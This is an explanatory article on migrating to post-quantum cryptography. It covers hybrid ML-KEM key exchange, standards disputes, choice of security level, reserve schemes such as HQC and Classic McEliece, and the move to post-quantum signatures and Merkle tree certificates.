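Keeping the classical key exchange protects traffic if the post-quantum scheme is broken, as SIKE was in 2022. But the protection may be temporary, because an eavesdropper can store recorded traffic until both schemes are broken. If someone breaks ML-KEM in 2029 and a quantum computer large enough to break the classical exchange arrives in 2036, the eavesdropper can then read hybrid traffic recorded in 2026. Ten years of secrecy might be enough for a merger, but not for patient records that must stay confidential for 25 years.

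The quantum case matters more for judging the November advice. X25519 can't help against Anthropic's lattice attack, or any improved version that still needs a quantum computer large enough to run Shor's algorithm, because a quantum computer far smaller than the current attack needs could already break X25519. Recommending an elliptic curve as insurance in response to that attack is therefore slightly odd.

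The recommendation to combine X25519 with ML-KEM makes more sense as a response to the general loss of confidence in structured lattices. If researchers had missed one way to exploit them, they might have missed another that runs on ordinary computers. X25519 could protect against such an attack, and also against a bug in new ML-KEM software.

### Why multiplying the odds can mislead

People often estimate the risk to a hybrid by multiplying the chances that each half will fail. As an example with invented numbers, suppose some data must stay secret for ten years, and imagine 1,000 ways those years could go. In 200 of these futures, someone builds a quantum computer that breaks X25519. In another 80, someone breaks it with ordinary computers. ML-KEM fails in 50 of the 1,000.

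If the two failures were independent, the hybrid would fail in 1.4% of the 1,000 futures (28% times 5%), or 14 of them. They probably aren't independent, because some attacks on ML-KEM would need a quantum computer, so ML-KEM is more likely to fail in the futures that have one.

Suppose 30 of ML-KEM's 50 failures happen in those 200 quantum futures. The hybrid fails in all 30, because X25519 is already broken there. ML-KEM's other 20 failures happen in the remaining 800 futures, and X25519 also fails in a tenth of those 20 cases, which adds two hybrid failures. The hybrid therefore fails in 32 futures, more than twice as many as before, even though neither method has become more likely to fail.

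Other shared causes would raise the number of futures in which both algorithms fail. An AI system that is very good at mathematics could find weaknesses in curves and lattices in the same month, and a bad random number generator could expose both keys. But the hybrid can't fail in more than 50 futures, because it fails only when ML-KEM does. The risk from ML-KEM alone is therefore an upper limit, and it is a much safer figure to plan with than the product of the two risks.

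### If 256-bit curves are weak

On these numbers, ML-KEM alone fails in 50 futures and the hybrid fails in 32, so adding X25519 protects the data in 18. This assumes a 10% chance that ordinary computers will break X25519. The NSA's warning and the unconfirmed rumor about P-256 suggest that the chance may be much higher.

| Chance that ordinary computers break X25519 | Futures in which ML-KEM alone fails | Futures in which the hybrid fails | Futures in which X25519 saves the data |
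|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 32 | 18 |
| 50% | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 100% | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Even if the curve is certain to fail, the hybrid is no easier to break than ML-KEM alone. The warning is therefore no reason to switch off a hybrid, but organizations should rely less on the curve. A company that chose a hybrid because it distrusted lattices might now have only lattices protecting its data.

A weakened curve could still protect some traffic. If an attack on X25519 costs millions of dollars, a criminal with a cheap attack on ML-KEM would still have to pay that much to read a hybrid connection. A foreign intelligence agency might pay it to read an embassy's traffic, but probably not an online shopper's.

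Valsorda is discussing removing 256-bit curves from the systems he helps run. But his immediate replacement is an ML-KEM hybrid, and the one he recommends for TLS still includes a 256-bit curve, X25519. This makes sense because ML-KEM provides the protection, and X25519MLKEM768 is the easiest way to get it. Latacora agrees with him about the curves and also tells its readers to turn on X25519MLKEM768.

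An organization that wants more than that can consider three changes. The failures column below is based on the same invented futures, with the assumption that ordinary computers will certainly break every 256-bit curve and have a 10% chance of breaking P-384. The other post-quantum scheme is assumed to have a 10% chance of failing whenever ML-KEM does.

| Response | Bytes sent by browser and server | Futures in which it fails | IETF status |
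|---|---|---|---|
| Keep X25519 with ML-KEM-768 | 1,216 and 1,120 | 50 | Standard, recommended |
| Use P-384 with ML-KEM-1024 | 1,665 and 1,665 | 32 | Standard, no recommendation |
| Combine ML-KEM with a scheme based on different mathematics | Depends on the scheme | 5 | No standard yet |
| Use ML-KEM-768 alone | 1,184 and 1,088 | 50 | Awaiting publication, no recommendation |

Combining P-384 with ML-KEM-1024 restores the classical backup if the problem is limited to smaller curves. RFC 10024 defines this combination for high-security uses, and it takes about 43% more bytes than the usual hybrid, X25519MLKEM768. It is a reasonable choice for a link between two offices whose owner controls both ends. On a public website it helps only visitors whose browsers support it, so the site should keep X25519MLKEM768 available too. Replacing X25519 with P-256, which RFC 10024 also allows, would help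 very little because the two curves are about the same size.

P-384 still can't protect against a large quantum computer, but two post-quantum schemes based on different mathematics could, which is why their row has by far the lowest number. That 5 depends on the schemes failing independently, which different mathematics makes more likely but doesn't guarantee.

Stebila and colleagues allow for combining two post-quantum schemes, or more than two schemes in total, so an organization could also keep the elliptic curve exchange. It is hard to find a second post-quantum scheme to combine with ML-KEM, because HQC has no final standard yet and the smallest Classic McEliece public key is 261,120 bytes, while a TLS 1.3 key share can hold at most 65,535. For now, organizations with long-lived secrets and their own engineers should prepare for such combinations, and others should use the hybrid available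 to them.

### What the IETF and NIST accept

The IETF's registry of TLS options marks the X25519MLKEM768 hybrid as recommended and the P-256 and P-384 versions as "N". When the IESG, the IETF's steering group, approved the specification, it said the main controversy was over which hybrids to recommend.

An "N" means the IETF has made no statement about whether the option is suitable, according to the official definition quoted in *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026). An "N" is easy to misread as a warning, but the option may be perfectly good and useful only in limited circumstances.

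NIST's certification of cryptographic products also matters to US agencies and their suppliers. NIST has not approved X25519, or combinations of it with other schemes as products in their own right, but its rules allow a key derived from two secrets if the first comes from an approved scheme. That is why X25519MLKEM768 puts ML-KEM's secret first, even though X25519 comes first in the name.

The same rule affects which software needs a certificate. With X25519MLKEM768, only the ML-KEM software needs one. In the P-256 and P-384 hybrids, the curve's secret comes first, so the curve software needs the certificate instead. An agency that already has certified P-384 software could therefore add ML-KEM-1024 before a certified version is available and still comply, but the half that protects it from quantum computers would be uncertified.

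In October, NIST's final transition report confirmed that hybrid key exchange can go through certification, according to Ivezic. NIST's general guidance on using schemes like ML-KEM also covers hybrids. A supplier can no longer reasonably say that federal rules force it to choose between classical and post-quantum key exchange.

### The dispute over ML-KEM alone

Before the warning about current encryption, cryptographers had spent more than a year arguing about whether the IETF should publish a way to use ML-KEM in TLS without an elliptic curve. Ivezic (2026) reports in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* that the working group asked its members three times whether to publish. The first call, in 2025, ended without consensus. In July 2026, after the third, the chairs declared rough consensus in favor.

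The chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. When a European Commission official asked how they had arrived at that figure, they replied that the emails were public and that they didn't intend to release any further analysis. Ivezic, who runs a quantum consultancy, thinks the decision was defensible but not the way the chairs counted support. That seems fair, because they chose whom to count and then declined to explain the choice. Connolly's specification was in the queue for publication by the autumn, with an "N" for all three versions of ML-KEM.

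The NSA is the best-known supporter of using ML-KEM alone. CNSA 2.0 requires ML-KEM-1024 for national security systems and doesn't require an elliptic-curve exchange alongside it. The agency has said that it is confident in the algorithm, that hybrids make products more complicated to build and test, and that system owners would later have to migrate again to remove the curve.

Some critics distrust the NSA's motives. In the 2000s it promoted Dual EC, a random number generator that many cryptographers believe contained a backdoor. That history is a good reason to check the NSA's technical arguments, but it isn't evidence of a flaw in ML-KEM. The NSA also tells the owners of classified American systems to use ML-KEM, which would make little sense if it knew how to break ML-KEM and thought others might find out how.

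Standards groups for mobile networks and Wi-Fi also wanted publication so they would have a stable document to refer to. Dukhovni (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, argued that publication would only explain how to use ML-KEM alone to people who had already decided to do so.

On the other side are Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI, which were recommending hybrids well before the lattice papers. Daniel Bernstein, the cryptographer who designed Curve25519, makes the fullest case in the cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), written in June. He compares keeping the curve to wearing a seatbelt, and gives several reasons to expect a crash:

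- Programmers make mistakes. The reference software for Kyber, ML-KEM's predecessor, needed three rounds of emergency patches for timing leaks, and most other Kyber and ML-KEM libraries needed patches too.
- Attacks on lattices keep getting slightly better. A 2010 paper estimated that a lattice of dimension 256 would take about 2^150 operations to break, and later papers have shown that this was far too optimistic.
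- A paper from February 2026 claims to save a few bits of work against ML-KEM by using its module structure, which people had said no attack could do.
- The mathematical proof connecting Kyber's security to the underlying lattice problem allows for a gap between them, and Kyber's documentation doesn't say how large it is.

The software argument is the strongest of these because it doesn't depend on a mathematical discovery. It is somewhat weaker for web browsing, because a timing attack usually needs many measurements of the same private key and a browser normally discards its key after one connection. But other bugs could expose a key immediately, and the curve's software has been tested for many more years.

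Bernstein also asked whether attacks on the simplest structured lattices would extend to the higher-rank ones in ML-KEM. Five months later, Anthropic's algorithm did this in theory. He was right to doubt that ML-KEM's lattices would stay out of reach, but this attack needs a quantum computer, so the classical key exchange he proposed as a safeguard wouldn't have helped.

Supporters of hybrids say that including the curve adds very little data or computing time. Lee (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, estimates the addition at 32 bytes and less than a millisecond of computing time, and concludes that ML-KEM alone is "strictly worse by every measure". ML-KEM alone is better on size, because it saves 32 bytes each way, but that is less than 3% of the key exchange. Lee's estimate of computing time looks right. In one test that Antipov quotes, a computer could do each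 X25519 operation at least 12,000 times a second, so the X25519 work for one connection would take each side about a tenth of a millisecond.

The NSA's concern about complexity applies more strongly outside TLS. Web servers already have well-tested X25519 software and a published way to combine it with ML-KEM. The designer of a military radio may have neither, and has to combine the two key exchanges correctly in a protocol that Kwiatkowski and colleagues' analysis doesn't cover.

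The difficulty of a second migration varies in the same way. Once nobody needs X25519, removing it from a web server could be as simple as deleting one option from a list. Removing it from equipment with cryptography built into its chips could require another round of testing and certification, or new equipment.

Organizations may not have to remove the curve. On a NIST mailing list, in *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, Bernstein asked whether the deadline for elliptic curves would also apply to hybrids. John Mattsson, another participant, understood the rules to mean that after 2035 NIST would stop counting the curve's contribution and rate a hybrid by its post-quantum half. That was his interpretation, not a ruling. If he is right, a hospital could leave X25519MLKEM768 running and remove the curve when it next replaced the software.

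The NSA has become more flexible, since its December advisory allows hybrids that follow RFC 10024. Valsorda took that as permission to use X25519MLKEM768, but RFC 10024 also defines P-384 with ML-KEM-1024, and the NSA had already approved each of them. The agency may have meant that pair, in which case the advice is less of a reversal than he suggests.

The doubt about 256-bit curves weakens the case for adding X25519 to ML-KEM, but it doesn't give an ordinary organization a reason to drop the curve. For a website or an office network, X25519 adds about 64 bytes and a fraction of a millisecond per connection, and it might still stop an attacker who has found a bug in the ML-KEM software. ML-KEM alone is a sensible choice mainly for organizations that must use it under their rules, or whose equipment can't run both.

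## Choosing a security level and a reserve scheme

ML-KEM comes in three sizes, and an organization has to pick one whether or not it also uses an elliptic curve. CIRG advises choosing the highest security level each application can support. Most computers can easily handle the largest size, but the computer at the other end has to support it too. Because all three sizes rely on the same mathematics, CIRG also "strongly" recommends that standards bodies add schemes based on different mathematics, and it uses that word for none of its other recommendations.

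### What a higher level costs

| | ML-KEM-512 | ML-KEM-768 | ML-KEM-1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public key | 800 bytes | 1,184 bytes | 1,568 bytes |
| Ciphertext | 768 bytes | 1,088 bytes | 1,568 bytes |
| Computing time, both sides together | 0.04 ms | 0.06 ms | 0.08 ms |
| Estimated operations for the best older attack | 2^151 | 2^215 | 2^287 |

The times and attack estimates come from the designers of Kyber, ML-KEM's predecessor. They measured Kyber's speed on an older Intel chip, and the times are calculated at three billion cycles a second.

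Moving from ML-KEM-768 to ML-KEM-1024 adds 864 bytes and about 0.02 milliseconds to a connection. A typical web page is about two million bytes, so no visitor would notice.

Packet limits cause more trouble than total size. A packet usually carries up to about 1,460 bytes of a web connection's data. The browser's opening message fits in one packet with an ML-KEM-512 key, but is at or over the limit with an ML-KEM-768 key. An ML-KEM-1024 key alone is too long for one packet. But the faulty servers and firewalls that Chrome exposed in 2024 failed because the message took two packets, and equipment that now handles two should usually handle ML-KEM-1024.

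Message size can be a bigger problem for VPNs. Many use the IKEv2 protocol to agree on keys, and IKEv2 can't split its own first message. If that message is too long, the network has to split it, and many firewalls drop the pieces. Engineers avoid this by starting with a small classical exchange and running ML-KEM in a later message, which IKEv2 can split.

Small devices have the most trouble with the larger parameter sets. Suppose an electricity meter's radio can send 100 useful bytes at a time. One key exchange takes 16 transmissions with ML-KEM-512, 23 with ML-KEM-768 and 32 with ML-KEM-1024. If one transmission in a hundred gets lost, the chance of finishing without resending anything falls from 85% with ML-KEM-512 to 72% with ML-KEM-1024.

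Some networks are too slow for even the smallest version, ML-KEM-512. Sigfox, which connects simple sensors, lets a device receive only four eight-byte messages a day, so an ML-KEM-512 ciphertext would take 24 days to arrive and an ML-KEM-1024 ciphertext would take 49.

### What a higher level buys

NIST estimates that trying every AES-128 key would take about 2^143 basic operations. By the designers' figures, breaking ML-KEM-512 would take 2^8 times as much work, ML-KEM-768 2^72 times, and ML-KEM-1024 2^144 times. Lattice attacks tend to improve by a few bits at a time, and each bit halves the work. Bernstein lists two papers, from October and December 2025, with claimed savings of a few bits each. A handful of such savings could eliminate ML-KEM-512's margin over AES-128, but ML-KEM-768's margin is much larger.

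ML-KEM-512, the smallest version, was controversial long before November. In *Kyber security level?*, Bernstein and Mattsson (2023) disagreed about whether NIST should standardize it. Bernstein saw a considerable risk that it was weaker than AES-128 and wanted NIST to drop it, though he accepted that the existing estimates might be too low as well as too high. Mattsson thought it was excellent that NIST had included it. A scheme slightly weaker than AES-128 would still be far too hard for anyone to break today, so ML-KEM-512 is reasonable for a device that can't handle a larger version, but on a laptop or a server it saves too little to justify the smaller security margin.

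It is harder to tell how much a higher level helps against Anthropic's attack. ML-KEM reaches higher levels by adding components of the same size, and in CIRG's formula that slows the attack, which suggests that a higher level helps.

CIRG doesn't say outright that using a larger version of ML-KEM helps, and it estimates how much work an attack would take only for the smallest version. Ryan lists the number of components, the size of the errors and the modulus among the values with an "outsized impact" on whether an attack succeeds. He thinks cryptographers should reassess the strength of each key size.

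This attack is too slow to threaten even ML-KEM-512, so it doesn't affect the choice of level today. The better reason to choose a higher level is the wider margin against ordinary attacks, which have been improving for a long time.

A higher security level helps much less if the weakness is in the shared structure. All three versions use components of size 256 in the same ring, so a serious flaw there could damage all of them.

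### Why the NSA requires 1024 and the web uses 768

The NSA's CNSA 2.0 list requires the largest versions of both standards, ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87, because, Valsorda explains, it aims for 256-bit security throughout. Most of the web has settled on ML-KEM-768, and Latacora tells its readers to enable X25519MLKEM768 "at a minimum".

The NSA set its requirement in 2022, so it isn't a reaction to the lattice papers. Valsorda also noticed that the agency's December advisory mainly recommends adopting post-quantum cryptography in general. Only a footnote explains that CNSA 2.0 is the specific guidance for national security systems. He infers that the NSA has no new concern about either standard. This is weak evidence, but an agency that had lost confidence in the middle sizes would probably have stressed the largest ones.

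The two policies suit different secrets. The NSA protects some files for most of a century, and a single security level simplifies purchasing. An ordinary web connection often encrypts its traffic with AES-128, which by these estimates is already easier to break than ML-KEM-768. A larger ML-KEM would still add a margin of safety against better lattice attacks, but an attacker who couldn't break the key exchange could try the cipher instead.

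CIRG's advice therefore suggests using ML-KEM-1024 on a private link between offices, but usually ML-KEM-768 on a public website, which can only use what its visitors' browsers support.

### Bernstein's case against structured lattices

On the cr.yp.to blog in June, five months before Anthropic's papers, Bernstein argued that structured lattices have a worrying record. His history goes roughly like this:

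1. In 2009 Craig Gentry introduced a celebrated system for computing on encrypted data. With the standard choice of structure, which ML-KEM shares, a quantum computer could break it in polynomial time. Jean-François Biasse and Fang Song published the details in 2025.
2. In 2012 Vadim Lyubashevsky, Chris Peikert and Oded Regev claimed strong guarantees for Ring-LWE. Their proof assumed that problems about ideal lattices, the kind with a single component, are hard. Bernstein thinks no expert would rely on that assumption today.
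3. NewHope, Kyber's direct predecessor, used ideal lattices and repeated the same guarantee when its designers submitted it to NIST in 2017.
4. Kyber's designers chose lattices with more components, citing advances in attacks on ideal lattices.

Anthropic's attack has since worked, in theory, against lattices with several components too.

Bernstein was replying to someone who gave two reasons for considering the risk in ML-KEM small. The first was that no known attack at these sizes used the structure of several components to beat the generic attacks. The second was that a proof links random cases of Module-LWE to the hardest cases of a lattice problem, so random keys can't be an unusually easy target. This person thought RSA and elliptic curves had no such proof.

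The argument from known attacks has held up fairly well. Bernstein's counterexample, a February paper, claims to save only a few bits, and Anthropic's attack is far slower than generic attacks at the sizes in use.

The proof is much less reassuring because it works only for lattices far larger than ML-KEM's. In 2023 Joel Gärtner wrote out a complete version for a simpler case and tried to make the dimension as small as possible, but Bernstein says the result is still far above 10,000. ML-KEM's largest version has dimension 1,024. Bernstein also shows that elliptic curves do have a link of this kind. Someone who can solve random cases on Curve25519 can solve any particular case by adding a random number to the secret, solving the new case and subtracting the number from the answer.

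Valsorda is more optimistic after November. He writes that the AI labs are clearly looking at ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and that this theoretical result is the best they found. Cloudflare calls post-quantum cryptography "still safe" and says the attack would take longer than the life of the galaxy. Both assessments are fair for published attacks. Bernstein is worried about attacks that nobody has found or published yet, so he and ML-KEM's defenders could both be right.

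His history is a good reason to have a reserve but not to avoid ML-KEM, which he himself recommends using alongside an elliptic curve. He has an interest in the outcome because he helped design Classic McEliece, one of the possible reserves. But Lyubashevsky and Peikert, whose work he criticizes, are members of CIRG, which also wants more variety. The request is probably sensible, since people who disagree this much are all making it.

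### Three reserve schemes

The main candidates for key exchange are HQC, Classic McEliece and FrodoKEM. The table lists versions designed to be about as strong as ML-KEM-768. HQC's sizes come from its designers' 2025 specification and may change.

| Scheme | Underlying problem | Public key | Ciphertext | First published | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-768 | Structured lattices | 1,184 bytes | 1,088 bytes | 2017, as Kyber | NIST standard |
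| HQC-3 | Structured error-correcting codes | 4,514 bytes | 8,978 bytes | 2016 | NIST selected it, no final standard |
| Classic McEliece 460896 | Disguised error-correcting codes | 524,160 bytes | 156 bytes | 1978, in its original form | ISO standard |
| FrodoKEM-976 | Unstructured lattices | 15,632 bytes | 15,792 bytes | 2016 | ISO standard |

Error-correcting codes were invented for noisy phone lines and radio links. The sender adds redundant bits, which the receiver uses to repair errors. Repair is quick if the receiver knows the code's hidden pattern but extremely slow if the code looks random, and researchers have been looking for faster methods since the early 1960s. In code-based encryption, the sender adds errors on purpose, and only the owner of the private key can remove them.

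HQC is the closest thing to a general replacement for ML-KEM. NIST chose it as a backup because it uses different mathematics from ML-KEM. HQC has a tiny chance of failing to decrypt correctly, and an attacker who could cause enough failures might learn something about the private key. PQShield's *NIST selects HQC for Standardization* gives the careful analysis of that failure rate as one reason NIST preferred HQC to its rivals.

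HQC is labelled "different mathematics", but it keeps its keys small by using a repeating pattern much like the one in structured lattices, with each row shifted from the one above. This is a weakness in a reserve, although nobody has published an attack that makes the pattern a serious problem, and Anthropic's result is about lattices. Someone who distrusts structure in general should prefer one of the other two.

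As of June 2026, NIST's status page, *PQC Standardization Process* (2017), listed no finished standard for HQC. According to Robinson's *FIPS 207* (2025), the standard will be FIPS 207. A company can test HQC now but should wait for the final standard, due around 2027, before building products around it.

Classic McEliece has had by far the most scrutiny. Quantum Computing Report traces it to a system Robert McEliece published in 1978. The key's owner starts with a code whose errors are easy to correct and publishes a disguised version that looks random. In 2008 Bernstein and two colleagues broke the system at the key size McEliece originally suggested, but the attack did not break the underlying design, and modern versions use much larger keys.

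Classic McEliece's public keys are too long for TLS. Their size matters much less if the two sides can exchange a key once and keep it for years. The scheme's ciphertexts are also far smaller than ML-KEM's. NIST did not select it in 2025, partly because of the key size and partly because ISO, the international standards body, was already working on it.

ISO published its standard on 5 June 2026. Quantum Computing Report describes Classic McEliece as the first post-quantum scheme in that standard, but ISO (2026) also added FrodoKEM in the next clause. ISO charges for its documents, but Josefsson's *Classic McEliece* (2026) provides a free transcription of the proposed text, which should help programmers who want to check it.

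FrodoKEM uses plain LWE, without the repeating structure that lets ML-KEM use a much smaller table of numbers. FrodoKEM-976 needs a table of 952,576 random numbers, compared with 2,304 for ML-KEM-768. The two communicating computers each generate the table from a short seed, so they don't have to send it, but each step of FrodoKEM still takes about a millisecond on a desktop computer. That is slow compared with ML-KEM but acceptable for most office networks.

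The three other Anthropic papers strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices, so they help FrodoKEM more than any other candidate. They support its choice of problem more than its key sizes, because a proof about very large lattices may give little assurance at dimension 976. An attack on very large lattices may likewise do little harm at that dimension.

Bernstein also disputes that FrodoKEM is the safe choice. He found that a large attack, feasible today, could decrypt one of 2^40 ciphertexts (about a trillion) sent to a single key of its smallest version. The designers renamed that version "ephemeral FrodoKEM" and published a revised one. Anyone who plans to keep a key for years should use the revised version.

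FrodoKEM is a good reserve against an attack that exploits the algebraic structure of ML-KEM's lattices, but a big improvement in generic lattice attacks would weaken both schemes. Only the code-based schemes would help if lattice cryptography failed altogether.

The FrodoKEM team has submitted a draft to the internet's cryptography research group. IETF's *Hybrid KEM in the IKEv2* (2025) is a draft for adding FrodoKEM to IKEv2, the VPN key-exchange protocol, which already allows up to seven extra key exchanges per connection. The IETF draft suggests financial services as a possible user.

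### A website, an archive and an electricity meter

X25519MLKEM768 is the right choice for a public website today. If the server also supports ML-KEM-1024, the site can accept it from browsers that offer it but shouldn't require it. A browser picks which type of key to send before hearing from the server, and if the server requires a different type, the browser has to start again, which delays the page.

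None of the reserves is ready for the site. When HQC is ready, it should add little delay, because a server can normally send about 14,600 bytes before it has to wait for a reply. HQC-3's ciphertext fits within that limit, but FrodoKEM-976's is too long and would add another wait.

An archive may not need public-key cryptography. Suppose a hospital has to keep a million scans secret for 50 years. If the same department encrypts and reads them, it can use AES-256 and guard the key.

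Public keys are useful if many clinics add scans that they shouldn't be able to read afterwards. Each clinic encrypts a scan with a fresh AES key, then uses the archive's public key to protect that AES key. Size matters in a completely different way here, because everyone shares one public key but every scan needs its own ciphertext. These are the figures at the highest level:

| Scheme | One public key | Added to each scan | Added to a million scans |
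|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-1024 | 1,568 bytes | 1,568 bytes | 1.6 GB |
| HQC-5 | 7,237 bytes | 14,421 bytes | 14.4 GB |
| FrodoKEM-1344 | 21,520 bytes | 21,696 bytes | 21.7 GB |
| Classic McEliece 8192128 | 1,357,824 bytes | 208 bytes | 0.2 GB |

Classic McEliece's huge key takes up less space than FrodoKEM's combined ciphertexts once the archive has 63 scans. The hospital could protect each AES key with both ML-KEM-1024 and Classic McEliece, using a well-reviewed method of combining them, so that an attacker would have to break both lattices and codes. That would add less than two kilobytes to each scan. Fifty years is long enough to justify the extra work, because the hospital can't re-encrypt a stolen copy.

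The electricity meter has to last perhaps 15 years and uses a slow radio. How often it exchanges keys matters more than the size of each exchange. If it exchanges keys once a month and derives its daily keys from the result, moving from ML-KEM-768 to ML-KEM-1024 adds nine transmissions a month, and it should use ML-KEM-1024. A battery-powered sensor that exchanges keys every hour might reasonably stay at ML-KEM-768, and should drop to ML-KEM-512 only if its memory or radio leaves no alternative.

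HQC-3 would take 136 transmissions per exchange, which the meter could manage once a month if its manufacturer leaves enough spare memory for the software. If the chip can't run any of these schemes, the manufacturer can install a different AES-256 key in each meter at the factory. But the electricity company would then have to guard a list of every meter's key, and a thief who copied the list could decrypt all the traffic.

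## Moving signatures, certificates and firmware

About three-quarters of human visitors reach Cloudflare's network using post-quantum key exchange. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) explains that those connections still rely on classical certificates to prove the site's identity. Even with ML-KEM, someone who could forge a bank's certificate could impersonate the bank, agree on one key with the customer and another with the bank, and read everything while relaying it between them.

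### Why signatures came later, and why that changed

Engineers left signatures until later because an eavesdropper can record traffic now and decrypt it once an attack exists, while a forged signature only works if somebody still checks signatures of that kind. Cloudflare's *Keeping the Internet fast and secure* (2025) likewise argued that post-quantum certificates were hard to justify turning on for websites, because they would slow connections and add no security until a large quantum computer existed.

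That argument assumed a forger would need a quantum computer. Valsorda moved signatures from "later" to "now" because he thinks, without official confirmation, that the undisclosed discoveries include an attack on 256-bit curves that runs on ordinary computers.

Signatures are also a better target for an expensive attack. Suppose it costs $10 million to recover one P-256 private key. Browsers and servers normally make new key-exchange keys for every connection, so recovering one of those exposes a single conversation. An attacker who instead recovers the key a manufacturer uses to sign updates gains control of every device that trusts it. A barely practical attack could therefore be a serious problem for signatures while most recorded traffic stayed safe.

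Key exchange should still go first where it only takes a settings change. But signatures take much longer to move, so an organization that finishes key exchange before starting on signatures will probably be late.

### What the new signatures cost

The last column shows the total for a typical web connection, which carries five signatures and two public keys. FN-DSA has no final standard, so its sizes come from its designers' proposal.

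| Scheme | Based on | Public key | Signature | One web connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | Elliptic curve | 32 bytes | 64 bytes | 384 bytes |
| ML-DSA-44 | Structured lattices | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | 14,724 bytes |
| ML-DSA-65 | Structured lattices | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes | 20,449 bytes |
| ML-DSA-87 | Structured lattices | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | 28,319 bytes |
| FN-DSA-512 | Structured lattices | 897 bytes | 666 bytes | 5,124 bytes |
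| SLH-DSA-128s | Hash functions | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | 39,344 bytes |

ML-DSA is the general-purpose choice, and its signatures take about as long to verify as today's. FN-DSA looks much better in the table, but NIST was still working on the standard in May, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Top Post-Quantum Cryptography Companies and NIST PQC Standards Guide*. FN-DSA signing also uses floating-point arithmetic, which is hard to program without leaking the private key through timing.

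An organization that distrusts lattices can already sign with SLH-DSA, a finished NIST standard, but for key exchange it would have to wait for HQC. The main drawback of SLH-DSA is the size of its signatures. The version in the table has the smallest, and those of other versions can be as large as 49,856 bytes.

The café example shows where the bytes go. The bank's server sends its own certificate, signed by an intermediate authority, and the intermediate's certificate, signed by a root that the browser already trusts. The bank's certificate also carries signatures from two public logs, which record new certificates so that the bank can spot any it didn't ask for.

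| What the server sends | With P-256 | With ML-DSA-44 |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's public key | 64 bytes | 1,312 bytes |
| The intermediate's public key | 64 bytes | 1,312 bytes |
| The intermediate's signature on the bank's certificate | 64 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
| The root's signature on the intermediate's certificate | 64 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
| Two log signatures | 128 bytes | 4,840 bytes |
| The bank's signature on this conversation | 64 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
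| Total | 448 bytes | 14,724 bytes |

The ML-DSA-44 total exceeds the roughly 14,600 bytes that a server can send before waiting for a reply, even without the names and dates in the certificates or the 1,120 bytes of hybrid key exchange. The wait adds one round trip, so if a round trip takes a tenth of a second, the page starts loading a tenth of a second later. Cao (2026), in *Network Impact of Post-Quantum Certificate Chain sizes on Time to First Byte*, measured this delay and found that it rises in jumps as the certificates outgrow each limit.

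Tech Times' *Post-Quantum TLS Certificates* (2026) reports that simply swapping in ML-DSA would push the opening exchange past 10 kilobytes and break roughly 5% of connections on real networks. A bank might tolerate a short delay, but it would quickly turn off the new certificates if that many connections failed.

### Merkle tree certificates

In a January 2025 talk, Valenta (2025), in *Making PQ signatures work in the WebPKI*, described three ways to shrink the total.

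The simplest option is to leave out the intermediate certificate, which works if browsers already have a copy. This removes one key and one signature, saving 3,732 bytes and bringing the total to 10,992. With the key exchange added, about 2,500 bytes remain for everything else.

Another idea, KEMTLS, replaces the bank's signature on the conversation with a second ML-KEM exchange. The bank's certificate contains an ML-KEM key, and the server proves its identity by decrypting something only the key's owner can decrypt. With ML-KEM-768, the server would send 2,548 fewer bytes. But KEMTLS removes only one of the five signatures, and engineers would have to change TLS itself.

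Merkle tree certificates save far more, and the browser makers have chosen them. The certificate authority hashes each certificate in a large batch. It then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until a single hash is left. The authority signs only that last hash.

In a batch of eight certificates, A to H, the proof that C belongs to the batch has three hashes: the hash of D, the joint hash of A and B, and the joint hash of E to H. The browser hashes C and combines the result with each of these in turn. If the final hash matches the top hash that the authority signed, C was in the batch. Changing one letter of C would change the final hash completely. Doubling the batch adds one hash to the proof, so a batch of a million needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

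Browsers can download the signed top hashes in advance, in their regular updates. The server then sends only its public key, its signature on the conversation and the proof, a total of 4,372 bytes with ML-DSA-44. It doesn't need to send separate log signatures because the tree is a public log.

Cloudflare expected these certificates to make the opening exchange even smaller than today's, which looks optimistic for a fully post-quantum connection. The test certificate it published still contained a P-256 key. An ML-DSA-44 key and signature alone take up 3,732 bytes, more than eight times the 448 bytes in the P-256 column. The new certificates leave out a lot of text that servers send today, but probably not enough to make up the difference.

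The saving also depends on the browser being up to date. Cloudflare expects the certificates to last about a week. If a laptop has been off for a fortnight, its browser won't have the latest top hash, and the server has to send a larger certificate that includes the signatures. *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Apple's rules call for three cosignatures and a validity of seven days. If a fallback certificate carried three ML-DSA-44 signatures, the total would be 11,632 bytes, slightly more than if the server just left out the intermediate.

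### When websites can use them

Google announced in *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (February 2026) that it had no immediate plan for Chrome to trust ordinary certificates with ML-DSA signatures from public authorities, so buying one won't let a website owner avoid the wait for Merkle tree certificates. Google intends to let a few experienced operators of certificate logs start issuing Merkle tree certificates in the first quarter of 2027, and to admit other authorities in the third quarter.

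Chrome and Cloudflare have already tested the certificates on real traffic, with an ordinary certificate as a backup for each one. In May, *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (Clements, 2026) invited organizations to apply from July to test their systems with Chrome.

Cloudflare also plans to become a certificate authority. *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (Zorz, 2026) reported that by the end of September it had applied to the Chrome, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla programs that decide which authorities to trust, and that all four applications were pending. On 3 December, Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for becoming fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027. It aims to be ready to issue free Merkle tree certificates by the end of March 2027. But GeekRadar stresses that being ready to issue them doesn't mean browsers will accept them,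 and the IETF hasn't finished the specification.

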